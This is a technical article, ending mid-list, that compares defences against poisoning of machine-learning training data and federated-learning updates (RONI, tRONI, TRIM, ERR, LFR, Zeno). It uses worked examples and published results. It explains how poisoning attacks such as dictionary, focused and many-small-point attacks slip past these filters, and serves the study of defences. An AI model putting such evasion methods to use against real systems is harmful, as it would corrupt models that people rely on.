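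The 2010 version also keeps separate counts for legitimate mail and spam, and rejects a candidate if either count falls too far. A dictionary attack pushes almost everything towards the spam label, so the filter catches more spam. In a single combined count, that gain would hide part of the damage to legitimate mail.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of data poisoning, lists RONI among the defences that don't require a clean validation set, but Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) write in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* that it requires a sizable one. The descriptions differ because RONI draws its validation messages from the existing inbox, so it needs no separate clean set but does depend on the inbox being mostly clean.

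A rough calculation shows how clean the calibration set has to be. Suppose ordinary messages have no effect on accuracy and each attack message reduces the number of correct answers by d. If attack messages make up a fraction q of the calibration set, the standard deviation of these effects is d√(q(1 − q)). Three standard deviations exceed d once q passes about 12.7%. The permitted loss is then larger than the loss from an attack message, so RONI accepts all the attack messages. In a calibration set of 50, seven attack messages are enough to cause this.

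### Results on dictionary attacks

Barreno and colleagues first ran RONI on 1,000 new, attack-free messages. On average, it wrongly rejected 2.8% of the legitimate mail and 3.1% of the spam. If the effects of ordinary messages followed a bell curve, a threshold of three standard deviations on each of two counts would reject at most about 0.3%. The actual rates were roughly ten times higher, which suggests that a few ordinary messages are much more disruptive than the rest.

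Dictionary emails were then added to inboxes of about 1,000 messages, at 1% of the inbox size. RONI removed all of them because each changed the error rates by more than five standard deviations from the median, above the threshold of three. The "optimal" attack in the table approximates an email containing every possible token.

| Training data | Legitimate mail classified correctly | Spam classified correctly |
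|---|---|---|
| No attack, no RONI | 97% | 80% |
| Optimal attack, no RONI | 4.6% | 100% |
| Usenet attack, no RONI | 47% | 99% |
| English dictionary attack, no RONI | 66% | 98% |
| RONI, with or without any of these attacks | 95% | 87% |

Without an attack, RONI lowers accuracy on legitimate mail by two percentage points, or by three if the starting accuracy is 98%, as Barreno and colleagues state elsewhere. The filter labels most of the affected messages "unsure" rather than spam. Accuracy on spam rises by seven points, even though the filter trains on fewer messages. Barreno and colleagues suggest that some ordinary emails do more harm than good in training, perhaps because they resemble attack emails.

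This is a good trade-off for a user whose inbox might be under a dictionary attack. The main practical objection is that RONI made training about a hundred times slower in these experiments.

### Why the validation set misses a targeted attack

In the *focused attack*, the targeted attack on SpamBayes, the attacker guesses some of the words in one future email, such as a competitor's bid, and sends spam containing them. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues found that RONI couldn't distinguish these attack emails from ordinary spam. The 2010 version did only a little better. RONI removed 7% of the attack emails when the attacker guessed 10% of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker guessed all of them.

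Barreno and colleagues ran 35 focused attacks, again at 1% of the inbox, and recorded how often the filter still correctly classified the target as legitimate.

| Share of the target's words guessed | Target recognised as legitimate, no RONI | Target recognised as legitimate, with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

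RONI protects about a fifth of the targets from a well-informed attacker. In the last row, the share protected is close to the 25% of attack emails that RONI removed. This may be because an attacker who knows every word sends nearly identical emails, so RONI tends to remove all or none of the emails aimed at a given target.

RONI fails against the focused attack because the validation set contains past mail, while the attack targets a message that hasn't arrived yet. A dictionary email raises the scores of words that appear everywhere, including in the validation messages, whereas a focused email raises the scores of a few names and phrases that those messages may not contain. RONI detects more focused emails when the attacker guesses more words, which Barreno and colleagues attribute to the greater overlap with other mail.

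Even if the validation set happened to include the target, RONI would have trouble detecting the attack. Misclassifying the target would lower the number of correct answers by one, which is within the drop of up to 4.4 that ordinary spam caused in the 2008 test. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* accordingly lists RONI among defences against untargeted poisoning.

The same limitation can make RONI reject useful data. Barreno and colleagues worry about what happens when a user correctly labels a new type of spam. The new messages may look unlike earlier spam and more like some of the legitimate mail in the training set, so training on them could cause a few errors on legitimate validation messages. If the validation set contains no spam of the new type, it can't show that the filter has become better at recognising it. RONI would therefore count only the errors and reject the messages, and the filter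 would learn more slowly. Barreno and colleagues say this effect is hard to quantify and may not matter in practice, and their experiments don't measure it. The same argument applies to new kinds of legitimate mail and, in federated learning, to honest clients with unusual data.

### Many points with small effects

RONI tests candidates one at a time, so an attacker can spread the damage across many points that each do little harm. An example from linear regression shows how far the combined harm can exceed the harm from any single point. Fitting a line through the origin to 100 clean points, 25 copies each of (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4), gives a slope of 1 and an error of 0. The attacker then adds copies of (4,0), and the defender tests each copy by how much it changes the mean squared error on the clean points.

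| Poisoned points added | Slope | Mean squared error on clean points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.979 | 0.0033 |
| 25 | 0.652 | 0.907 |

If the defender rejects any point that adds more than 0.01 to the error, each of the 25 poisoned points passes when tested alone. Together they add 0.907, about 277 times the effect of one, although their separate effects sum to only 0.08. The combined effect is larger because the error depends on the square of the change in slope. While the poisoned points are few, doubling their number roughly doubles the change in slope and so roughly quadruples the error.

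In this example, the defender could set the threshold just above zero, because the clean points lie exactly on a line and adding another clean point has no effect. Real data are noisy, so a threshold has to allow for the ordinary variation that Barreno and colleagues measure with their calibration set. Poisoned points whose effect is within that allowance can go undetected. *Dancing in the Dark* (2018), which applies a RONI threshold to client updates, reports that a lower threshold removes attackers sooner but also produces more false positives.

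The 2010 version tests each candidate against base sets drawn from the original inbox, which contains none of the other candidates. A defender could instead add each accepted point to the base set before testing the next. The second poisoned point would then add 0.0093 to the error and the third 0.0146, so a threshold of 0.01 would stop the attack after two points. A threshold of 0.05 would still admit all 25, because no single point adds more than 0.047.

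Using a smaller base set is another partial remedy. With four clean points, one at each position, a single copy of (4,0) moves the slope to 0.652, the same value that 25 copies produce with 100 clean points, so an effect that was too small to notice becomes obvious. However, a small base set also magnifies the effects of noisy but honest points, as the 2008 test on ordinary spam showed. The defender has to find a size at which poisoned points stand out from honest ones, and the RONI papers give no rule for choosing it. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) similarly criticises RONI, noting that the way a defender draws subsets can affect both how many poisoned points the test finds and how many of its rejections are correct. It also calls RONI "sample-inefficient".

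TRIM handles this attack better because it evaluates all the points together. A line fitted to all 125 points has a slope of 0.652. The residual is 2.61 at (4,0) and at most 1.39 at any clean point, so keeping the 100 points with the smallest residuals removes all 25 poisoned points in one step, provided the defender knows how many to keep. In the regression tests by Jagielski and colleagues, RONI sometimes produced a worse model than using no defence.

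### tRONI and the need to know the target

Suciu and colleagues propose a version of RONI for targeted attacks, called *target-aware RONI* or tRONI. It measures a training example's effect on the target alone, so the result isn't diluted by hundreds of unrelated validation examples. For each training example, tRONI does the following:

1. Draw several small subsets of the training data, choosing only subsets whose classifiers label the target correctly.
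2. Add the example to each subset and train new classifiers.
3. Reject the example if the share of these classifiers that mislabel the target exceeds a threshold.

After going through the whole training set, tRONI lowers the threshold and repeats the process on the remaining examples. The first pass removes the examples with the most obvious effects, and later passes check for subtler effects.

To use tRONI, the defender must know both the target and its correct label. Suciu and colleagues assume that the defender learns these from an error the model has already made. A company that discovers its filter blocked a competitor's bid could use tRONI to look for the emails responsible and retrain without them. It couldn't have used tRONI to prevent the block, because it didn't yet know which email to protect. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020)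 also identifies this need to know the target as the method's central assumption. tRONI is therefore better suited to repairing a model than to screening new data.

Suciu and colleagues tested both rules against their own targeted attack, StingRay. To get a malicious Android app past a malware detector, StingRay adds a few of that app's features to each of a set of harmless apps, so the detector learns to associate those features with harmless software. StingRay is designed to exploit the weakness in the regression example, and it discards any poisoned example whose individual effect is above a set limit.

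The table covers the malware detector and two other systems, one that predicts which software vulnerabilities attackers will exploit and one that predicts which organisations will suffer data breaches. An attack counts as fixed if the model labels the target correctly again after the defence removes the examples it rejects. The last column compares the repaired model's overall performance with that of an unpoisoned model.

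| Application | Average number of poisoned examples | Attacks fixed by RONI | Attacks fixed by tRONI | Performance after tRONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detection | 77 | 0% | 15% | 98% |
| Exploit prediction | 7 | 0% | 40% | 67% |
| Breach prediction | 18 | Did not finish | 20% | 96% |

Neither rule was practical for a fourth application, an image classifier, because each would have required training more than 50,000 neural networks for every threshold.

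RONI's zeros come from a modified version that lowers its threshold over several passes, which Suciu and colleagues used because they assumed that the defender had no clean data set aside for validation. The malware result covers only the 97 successful attacks on which RONI finished in time. Still, the result agrees with the SpamBayes experiments, in which RONI had a clean inbox but missed most focused-attack emails.

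tRONI improves on this but fails in most cases, even though the defender tells it exactly which error to look for. Knowing the target solves the problem of the validation set, but tRONI still judges examples one at a time. Its success rate was highest where the attack used 7 poisoned examples and lowest where it used 77, as one would expect if attacks that use more examples need less from each. Three applications are too few to establish this pattern, and they differ in other ways. Suciu and colleagues give two reasons for the better result on exploit prediction. The attack used few examples, and the attacker could alter only the features that came from Twitter posts, which made each poisoned example's effect larger when tRONI tested it on small subsets. The repair was also expensive there, since the exploit predictor lost a third of its overall performance.

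## Applying the two rules to client updates

A federated server can't run RONI or TRIM in their original form, because it has no training points to test. As Fang and colleagues note, their model poisoning attacks add no malicious data, so a filter for data points would have nothing to remove even if the server could run one.

The clients have the data, so the server could tell each of them to run TRIM or RONI before training. Honest clients would comply, but a client under the attacker's control can skip the filter, or run it and then send a manipulated update. The server can't check because the data never leave the client.

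### When a client can filter its own data

Local filtering still makes sense for an honest client whose data someone else has corrupted. A hospital may import records from a laboratory that an attacker has broken into, or a phone may train on messages that an attacker sent to its owner. Such a client benefits from removing the poison and has access to all its training points, as a central trainer does. TRIM's conditions then apply to each client separately. The client must estimate how many of its own points are poisoned, and its clean points must outnumber the poisoned ones, regardless of how clean the other clients' data are.

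An experiment by Fang and colleagues shows why the distribution of poisoned examples among clients matters. They divided 6,000 images of handwritten digits among 100 clients, about 60 each, and generated 240 poisoned examples with an optimisation method. When they gave all 240 to one client, that client had four poisoned examples for every clean one, far too many for TRIM. When they spread them over 20 clients, each had about 12, or one for every five clean ones, which is within TRIM's range. With the mean as the aggregation rule, the global model's error rate rose from 0.10 to 0.11 in the first case and to 0.15 in the second. Local trimming might therefore help against the more harmful arrangement, but the experiment included no local filter, and a digit classifier would need a trimmed loss like ITLM's instead of residuals.

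### ERR and LFR step by step

To handle clients that won't filter themselves, ERR and LFR treat each client update as RONI treats an email. The server needs a small validation set and an upper bound c on the number of compromised clients. In each round it does the following:

1. Combine all m client updates with the usual aggregation rule. Call the result model A.
2. For each client in turn, combine the other m − 1 updates. Call the result model B.
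3. Measure A and B on the validation set. ERR uses the error rate, and LFR uses the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the classifier gives a high probability to the right answer.
4. Subtract B's score from A's. This difference is the client's *error rate impact* or *loss impact*. A positive value means that including the update makes the global model worse.
5. Remove the c updates with the largest impact and combine the rest with the same aggregation rule.

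A third version, Union, removes every update that either test would remove, so it discards between c and 2c updates.

Model A is the same for every client, so the ranking depends only on the B models. The server therefore removes the c clients whose individual exclusion gives the best results on the validation set.

Fang and colleagues derived LFR from TRIM, but the two work quite differently. TRIM needs no trusted data and rescores every point after each refit. LFR makes a single pass, leaving out each update in turn and scoring it by its effect on the model's performance on separate trusted data. This is RONI's procedure with aggregation in place of retraining. From TRIM, LFR takes its use of a loss and a removal count fixed in advance. But ERR also removes a fixed number, whereas RONI itself uses a threshold.

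ERR and LFR are therefore the same procedure with different scores. If LFR does better than ERR in an experiment, that suggests loss is a better measure than error rate, but it is little evidence about whether TRIM is better than RONI.

### An example with five clients

Suppose five clients are fitting a line through the origin, and the correct slope is 1. Four honest clients send slopes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a malicious client sends 0.0. The server averages the slopes. Its validation set is (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4), and its loss is the mean squared error. For a slope θ, the loss is 7.5(θ − 1)², since the average of x² over the four points is 7.5.

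The mean of all five slopes is 0.8, which gives model A a loss of 0.30. The server then leaves out each client in turn.

| Update left out | Slope of model B | Loss of model B | Loss impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 (malicious) | 1.000 | 0 | +0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.775 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| 1.0 (either one) | 0.750 | 0.47 | −0.17 |
| 1.1 | 0.725 | 0.57 | −0.27 |

Only the malicious update has a positive impact. With c = 1, LFR removes it and the global slope becomes exactly 1.

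With c = 2, LFR also discards the honest 0.9. This update is no further from the truth than 1.1, but its impact is higher because the server measures it while the malicious update is still in the average. The malicious update pulls the mean down, and 1.1 offsets more of that pull than 0.9 does, so it looks more useful. If the server removed 0.0 and then measured again, 0.9 and 1.1 would have equal impacts. Unlike LFR, TRIM rescores in this way.

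The mistake does little harm here, because the remaining updates average 1.033 and give a loss of 0.008 instead of 0.30. Setting c too low can do more damage. If a second malicious client also sends 0.0 and the server still uses c = 1, one of the two malicious updates stays in the average, and the slope is again 0.8.

### Ranking and fixed thresholds

A server could instead reject every update whose impact exceeds a fixed threshold. In the example, a threshold of zero removes only the malicious update, regardless of the server's estimate of c. Ranking always removes c updates, even when nobody is attacking, whereas a threshold may then remove none. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their filters make the global model slower to adapt to new data, because the server may discard the updates that reflect it.

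But a threshold has to suit the number of clients. If 80 honest clients all send 1.0 and 20 malicious ones all send 0.0, the compromised share is still 20%, and the mean is still 0.8 with a loss of 0.30. Leaving out one malicious client now moves the mean only to 0.808, so its loss impact is 0.024. A threshold of 0.1 would have caught the single attacker among five clients but misses all 20 among 100, just as a RONI threshold misses many poisoned points with small effects. Ranking updates by impact still works, because each honest update has an impact of −0.006.

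Impacts also change during training, as the model improves and the loss levels off. The 2010 version of RONI handled this kind of variation by calibrating its threshold on ordinary mail. A federated server would have to recalibrate throughout training, using updates known to be unpoisoned.

### Error rates move in steps

With 100 validation examples, an error rate can only be a multiple of 0.01. Leaving out one client in a hundred usually changes the model too little to change any prediction, so many clients will have an error rate impact of exactly zero, and ERR can't rank them against each other.

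Unlike the error rate, the loss doesn't change in steps. Suppose an update lowers the probability that the classifier gives to the right digit in one image from 0.60 to 0.51. The right digit is still the most probable, so the error rate doesn't change. But the cross-entropy loss on that image rises from 0.51 to 0.67, which adds 0.0016 to the average over 100 images. That is enough to rank the client higher than a client whose update had no effect.

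A validation set of 10,000 examples would reduce ERR's steps to 0.0001, but few servers will have that much trusted data.

### How the filters performed

Fang and colleagues tested the filters on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a logistic regression classifier and 100 clients, 20 of them compromised. They drew a validation set of 100 examples at random from the test data. This choice favours the filters, since the validation examples came from the same distribution as the data used to measure the final error rate.

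The attacker knew only the data and models on its own 20 clients. It used one of two untargeted attacks, both of which push the global model in the direction opposite to its normal training:

- The attack on the trimmed mean sets each parameter slightly beyond the range that the attacker expects from honest clients.
- The attack on Krum submits 20 nearly identical models, shifted as far as the attacker estimates it can go with Krum still selecting one of them.

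Each attack also affects aggregation rules for which the researchers didn't design it. The table gives the final error rate for each combination.

| Aggregation rule | Attack designed for | No filter | ERR | LFR | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
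| Median | Krum | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Krum | Krum | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Krum | Trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Without an attack, the error rate was 0.12 for the trimmed mean, 0.13 for the median and 0.14 for Krum, with or without a filter.

LFR works best against the attack on the trimmed mean, where it returns the error rate to its no-attack level for both the trimmed mean and the median. ERR barely lowers the error rate for the trimmed mean and raises it for the median. Much of this difference is probably because an error rate measured on 100 examples can only change in steps of one percentage point. Each malicious update shifts the combined model slightly in the same wrong direction, which can change the loss but is usually too small a shift to change the error rate.

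The filters did harm in several cases. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the removal of honest updates, but that can't be the whole explanation, because removing 20 honest updates had no effect when there was no attack. The effect depends on which updates remain. If all 20 discarded updates are honest, the compromised share rises from 20 in 100 to 20 in 80, or 25%. Discarding 20 updates at random would leave the share at 20% on average, so ERR may have done worse than random removal when it raised the median's error rate from 0.19 to 0.25.

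An attacker can also choose whichever attack works better. On these figures, the worst result is 0.18 for the trimmed mean with LFR and 0.19 for the median with no filter. Adding LFR to the trimmed mean therefore gains very little over switching to the median, and LFR needs trusted data.

These results come from one dataset and one simple classifier, with a single proportion of clients compromised. There is little independent evidence to add to them. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences in their 2025 benchmark, but did not include ERR or LFR.

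### Why leaving out one update fails with Krum

The worst figures in the table are for Krum under the attack designed for it. LFR reduces the error rate from 0.72 to 0.58, but the model is still useless. A small example suggests why. Suppose 11 clients send slopes and the server uses Krum with c = 4. Seven honest clients send 0.8, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.2, and four malicious clients all send 0.65. Krum selects 0.65 because each malicious update has three identical neighbours and two more close by at 0.8.

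Krum selects 0.65 whichever update the server leaves out, even if it is a malicious one, because identical copies remain. So all 11 loss impacts are exactly zero, and ranking the updates by impact can't distinguish the malicious ones from the honest ones. If the server broke the tie by removing four updates at random, it would have a 1 in 330 chance of removing all the malicious ones.

In the real attack the malicious models differ slightly, so their impacts would be close to zero instead of exactly zero. Union may do best here, with an error rate of 0.48, because it can remove up to 40 updates instead of 20 and so has a better chance of breaking up the group of copies.

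### Scoring each client model on its own

The server can avoid this problem by testing each client's model without combining it with the others. In the example with 11 clients, each of the four identical copies, with a slope of 0.65, has a loss of 0.92 on the validation points, while no honest slope has a loss above 0.30. The drawback is that a model can do poorly alone and still improve the average, as one from an honest client with unusual data might.

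*Pocket Diagnosis* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to medical diagnosis with *random forests*, collections of decision trees that vote on an answer. It sets out the task as TRIM does, as a search for the subset of client models with the lowest total squared error on validation data. However, its algorithm rejects any model whose total error reaches a fixed threshold, by default 80 for 100 validation examples. The two labels are −1 and 1, so a wrong answer on which all the trees agree adds 4 to a model's total and a right one adds 0. If the trees always agree, the default rejects any model with at least 20 wrong answers in 100. This threshold is easier to interpret than one on loss impact and doesn't depend on the number of clients, but the right value depends on how hard the diagnosis is.

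Two methods from 2025 need neither a threshold nor a value for c. In *FedGreed* (2025), the server averages the client models with the lowest loss on trusted data and decides in each round how many to include. If it includes all of them, the result is plain averaging. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, group clients by their loss. They report that the method needs only one honest client besides the server and significantly outperforms the mean, trimmed mean, median and Krum on three image datasets. Those four rules have no access to trusted data, so much of the advantage could come from the data rather than from how the method uses it. The attacks were also simple: wrong labels, updates with reversed signs, and random noise.

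### Zeno's validation score

An earlier method also scores each update separately, but measures the improvement it brings instead of the quality of the resulting model. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, designed it for distributed training in which each worker sends a *gradient*, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The server moves the model a short way in the opposite direction. If x is the current model and u is a worker's gradient, the score is

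f(x) − f(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²,

where f is the loss on a few validation examples, γ is the learning rate and ρ is a small constant. The first two terms give the fall in loss that this gradient would produce by itself. The last term penalises large gradients, since a small faulty one does less harm and the honest ones can cancel it more easily.

The server discards the b gradients with the lowest scores and averages the rest. The number b must be at least the number of faulty workers, so that there are at least as many honest gradients as places in the average. Every gradient the server keeps then scores at least as well as the honest gradient of the same rank. Some of these gradients may still be malicious, and the guarantee is only that they do no worse than honest ones on the validation examples. This holds even when most workers are faulty.

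Xie and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers and only four validation images per step. When 12 workers sent gradients with the sign reversed, Zeno was the only method that kept training from diverging, although it learned more slowly than with no faults. The other methods included the mean, the median and Krum, none of which can be expected to work when most workers are faulty. With 8 faulty workers even the mean did well, because the honest gradients outweighed reversed ones of the same size, which a stronger attacker would have enlarged.

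The server draws its validation examples after the gradients arrive, so an attacker can't fit a gradient to those particular examples. However, Xie and colleagues assume that the server can draw fresh examples from the same distribution as the training data. Even in their test with different data on each worker, the server held the whole dataset, whereas a federated server seldom has comparable data.

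### Residuals without a validation set

One adaptation needs no trusted data. Fu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Attack-Resistant Federated Learning with Residual-based Reweighting*, compare the clients' parameters with each other. Their "residual" is different from TRIM's, because it involves no predictions or training points. For each parameter, the server does the following:

1. Sort the clients' values from lowest to highest.
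2. Fit a line to the sorted values, with rank as the input. The fitting method, called *repeated median regression*, takes medians of the slopes between pairs of points, so a few extreme values hardly affect it.
3. Compute each value's vertical distance from the line. This is the residual.
4. Give the value a confidence of 1 if the residual is small and a lower one as it grows. If the confidence falls below a set minimum, change it to zero and replace the value with the one on the line.

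The server then adds up each client's confidences over all parameters and uses the totals as weights in an average of the client models. Parameters on which the confidences vary widely count for more in the total. If all parameters counted equally, an attacker could train honestly, change 10% of the parameters to extreme values and keep about 90% of its weight.

In the earlier example with five clients, the sorted slopes are 0.0, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and the fitted line is 0.7 + 0.083 × rank. The malicious value is 0.78 below the line, while every honest value is within 0.05 of it. With the researchers' standard settings, each honest client has a confidence of 1 and the malicious one has 0.18, so the global slope is 0.96. This is slightly worse than LFR's result with the right c, but the server needs neither a validation set nor a value for c.

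Fu and colleagues' method relies on most clients being honest, and its two settings determine how much disagreement it tolerates. In tests with ten clients on CIFAR-10, four of which relabelled cats as dogs, its accuracy was 85.8%, compared with 82.0% for the median and 82.4% for the trimmed mean. On Amazon book reviews, again with four attackers in ten, all three methods scored about 91%, while plain averaging fell to 10%. Fu and colleagues did not design either attack to keep residuals small.

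### What each method requires

| Method | Labelled data on the server | Setting the operator must choose | Looks at each client separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERR, LFR and Union | Yes | c, an upper bound on compromised clients | Yes |
| Error threshold for random forests | Yes | The threshold | Yes, in encrypted form |
| Lowest-loss selection (the two 2025 methods) | Yes | No estimate of the number of attackers | Yes |
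| Zeno | Yes | b, at least the number of faulty workers, and the size penalty ρ | Yes |
| Residual-based reweighting | No | Two tolerance settings | Yes |

The labelled data may be the hardest item to supply, because federated learning exists largely for cases where nobody can collect the data centrally. Wang and colleagues warn that gathering clean data for the server can leak private information and use extra energy. Kritharakis and colleagues suggest using data that the operator owned before training began, or having a trusted client temporarily act as the server. Ma and colleagues collect validation data from honest clients, so the operator must know some honest clients in advance.

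The validation data must also resemble the clients' data. Suppose the validation points in the five-client example come from a different population and follow a line of slope 0.5. The malicious update of 0.0 now pulls the mean towards the validation data, so its loss impact is −1.2, the best of the five. With c = 1, LFR keeps it and rejects the honest update of 1.1.

Using a small or unrepresentative dataset to judge updates is still less risky than training on it. Cao and colleagues considered adding the update from FLTrust's reference model to the average with full weight, but warn that this can harm the global model because the server has little data, and that data may differ from the clients'. LFR avoids this risk because its validation data only affect which clients are chosen.

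### The conflict with secure aggregation

Every method in the table also examines clients one by one, which many federated systems try to prevent. A client's update can reveal information about its data, so engineers use *secure aggregation*, a family of protocols in which the server learns the sum of the updates but no individual update. A common technique adds random numbers that cancel out in the sum. For example, two clients with updates of 0.9 and 1.1 might agree on the random number 37.2. The first adds it and sends 38.1, and the second subtracts it and sends −36.1. The server can't work out either update from one message alone, but it can add the two messages to get the correct total of 2.0.

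A server that receives only sums of clients' updates can't sort the clients' values, measure the distance between two updates or test one client's model. It therefore can't use Krum, the median, the trimmed mean, ERR or LFR.

Running the leave-one-out test on secure sums can still expose individual updates. In the example with five clients, the sum of all the slopes is 4.0, and the sum without the second client is 3.1. A server that knows both can subtract them to recover that client's update of 0.9. When the aggregation rule is the mean, running ERR or LFR in the ordinary way therefore reveals every update that secure aggregation was supposed to hide.

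Ma and colleagues avoid this problem for their random forests by computing the scores without decrypting the models. Each client encrypts its model with its own key, and the cloud server and the client together calculate the model's error on encrypted validation data. The server can then reject bad models without reading them. But each client helps calculate its own score, and the security analysis assumes that all clients follow the protocol. It considers an attacker who can poison training data but can't send a manipulated model or cheat during the calculation, so the method doesn't cover the kind of model poisoning that ERR and LFR were meant to stop.

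*FedGT* (2023) offers a compromise based on *group testing*, the idea behind pooling blood samples to find a few infected people with fewer tests. The server sees only the combined update of each group of clients and checks it on a validation set of 100 examples. Because the groups overlap, the server can infer the likely attackers from which groups do badly, and it then excludes them. In one experiment, 15 clients form eight groups of four. Eight sums aren't enough to work out all 15 updates, though each one reveals more than a single sum over all clients would. The server runs the test only once during training, so it would miss a client that starts attacking afterwards.

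Larger groups protect clients' privacy better because they hide individual updates, but they also make a malicious update harder to detect. If three honest clients send a slope of 1.0 and a malicious one sends 0.0, the group's mean has a loss of 0.47 on the earlier validation points. With 14 honest clients instead of three, the loss is only 0.03, which is much harder to distinguish from the ordinary differences between honest clients.

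## Accuracy and running time as the poisoning rate rises

TRIM and RONI both get worse as the attacker controls more of the data. TRIM's guarantee weakens gradually and disappears once half the data are poisoned. RONI uses other data to evaluate each point, so it starts to fail when those data are poisoned too.

### What TRIM's bound allows at each rate

Theorem 2 bounds the error of TRIM's exact solution on part of the clean data. The bound depends on α, the ratio of poisoned to clean points. At a poisoning rate r, α is r/(1 − r), so the error factor 1/(1 − α) is (1 − r)/(1 − 2r). The bound covers a fraction 1 − α of the clean points. The figures below are calculated from the theorem, not measured.

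| Poisoning rate | Error factor | Share of clean points covered |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.04 | 96% |
| 10% | 1.125 | 89% |
| 16.7% | 1.25 | 80% |
| 20% | 1.33 | 75% |
| 30% | 1.75 | 57% |
| 40% | 3 | 33% |
| 50% | No limit | 0% |

Jagielski and colleagues quote a factor of 1.25 for an α of 20%, which is a poisoning rate of 16.7%. Their experiments go up to a rate of 20%, where the factor is 1.33.

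As the poisoning rate rises, the total squared error that the theorem allows on the covered points stays the same, because the factor multiplied by the share of clean points covered is always 1. The factor rises only because that total is spread over fewer points. However, the share of clean points that the theorem doesn't cover also rises, from a quarter at a poisoning rate of 20% to two thirds at 40%.

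The bound also applies only to the exact solution, and TRIM's search can fail well before the rate reaches 50%. In the earlier regression example, 100 clean points lie on the line of slope 1 and the poisoned points are copies of (4,0). TRIM finds the right line if its first fit has a slope above 0.5, because (4,0) then has a larger residual than any clean point. At a poisoning rate of 20% (25 copies), practically every random start gives such a slope. At one third (50 copies), only about 32% of starts do, and at 40% (67 copies), fewer than 1% do.

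A typical failed run with 50 copies ends at a slope of 0.467 and a mean squared error of 2.13 on the clean points. Ordinary least squares on all 150 points gives an error of 2.00, so TRIM does slightly worse than no defence in such a run. Ten random starts would find the right line about 98% of the time at a poisoning rate of one third, but only about 7% at 40%. Restarts are therefore most useful at moderately high rates.

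### Poison in RONI's base and validation sets

If a defender draws RONI's base sets from data that contain poison, some of the sets will contain it too. The chance that a set of g points is entirely clean is (1 − r)^g, the formula that Wen and colleagues use for the groups in Proda. The table applies it to the 20-message base sets in the 2008 version of RONI and the 100-message sets in the 2010 version. These figures are also calculated rather than measured.

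| Poisoning rate | 20-point base set is clean | 100-point base set is clean | Average number of poisoned points in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.2 |
| 4% | 44% | 1.7% | 0.8 |
| 10% | 12% | 0.003% | 2 |
| 20% | 1.2% | Less than one in a billion | 4 |

Poison in the base set hides the effect of further poison, though it doesn't make the test useless straight away. The word in the earlier example appears in a fifth of legitimate messages and in no ordinary spam. With a base set of 10 legitimate and 10 spam messages, adding a dictionary email raises the word's score by 0.31 if none of the spam messages is already a dictionary email, by 0.08 if two are, and by only 0.03 if four are. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the typical attack email therefore has less than a tenth of the effect it would have on a clean base set.

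Poison in the validation set is worse because it can reverse the test's result. Suppose the base set is 20 clean points on the line of slope 1, five at each of the four positions. The validation set has 50 points, of which 40 are clean and 10 are copies of the attacker's (4,0). The base model has an error of 3.20 on this validation set, all of it from the poisoned points. Adding one copy of (4,0) to the base set lowers the error to 2.67, so RONI keeps the poisoned point.

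The 2010 version also needs a calibration set with less than about 12.7% poison, as calculated earlier.

None of this arises if the defender has an older collection of clean data. Barreno and colleagues drew all their base, validation and calibration sets from mail that predated the attack. RONI then tests each new message separately, so the result for one message doesn't depend on how many of the others are poisoned. It should catch dictionary emails as easily at a rate of 20% as at 1%. But the number of poisoned messages it misses still grows with the rate. Against the best-informed focused attack, RONI removed a quarter of the attack emails and wrongly removed about 3% of ordinary mail. At those rates, a batch that was 20% poisoned would still be about 16% poisoned after filtering.

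### TRIM and RONI on the same data

Jagielski and colleagues compared TRIM and RONI on datasets of house prices, loan interest rates and warfarin doses. They took 1,400 records from each dataset, used a third of them for training, and added poison at rates of 4%, 8%, 12%, 16% and 20%. They ran each experiment five times with both ridge regression and LASSO, using the strongest attack they had found for each combination of model and dataset.

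Without a defence, the damage depended heavily on the dataset. For LASSO on the loan data, the mean squared error under the strongest attack rose slowly with the poisoning rate, from 0.030 at 12% to 0.034 at 16% and 0.038 at 20%. On house prices it was 0.369 at all three rates, so raising the rate from 12% to 20% did no further damage. Prices in that experiment run from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.369 means a typical prediction is off by about 60% of the price range. For warfarin, a rate of 8% changed the predicted dose by at least 75% for half of the patients. At 20%, the corresponding change was 139% with LASSO.

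TRIM's error stayed within 1% of the unpoisoned model's for ridge and LASSO at every rate. It therefore barely changed as the poisoning rate rose from 4% to 20%, although the bound would permit a one-third increase in error at 20%, even for the exact solution. For LASSO on house prices, TRIM's error was 6.4% lower than the unpoisoned model's, perhaps because TRIM also discarded some clean but unusual houses that made the model worse.

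RONI did much worse than TRIM. Jagielski and colleagues report that TRIM's error was lower than RONI's by a factor of up to 71.13, and that RONI's error was in one case 18.11% higher than with no defence. These two figures almost certainly describe the same experiment, because the attack on ridge regression for house prices multiplied the error by 60.22, and 60.22 × 1.1811 is 71.13. With no defence, the error would have been about 60 times TRIM's. RONI added 18% to that error, and the rest of the gap reflects the strength of the attack.

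There are several reasons not to treat this as a fair contest between the two rules:

- The designers of TRIM ran the test and gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned points. RONI had no comparable help.
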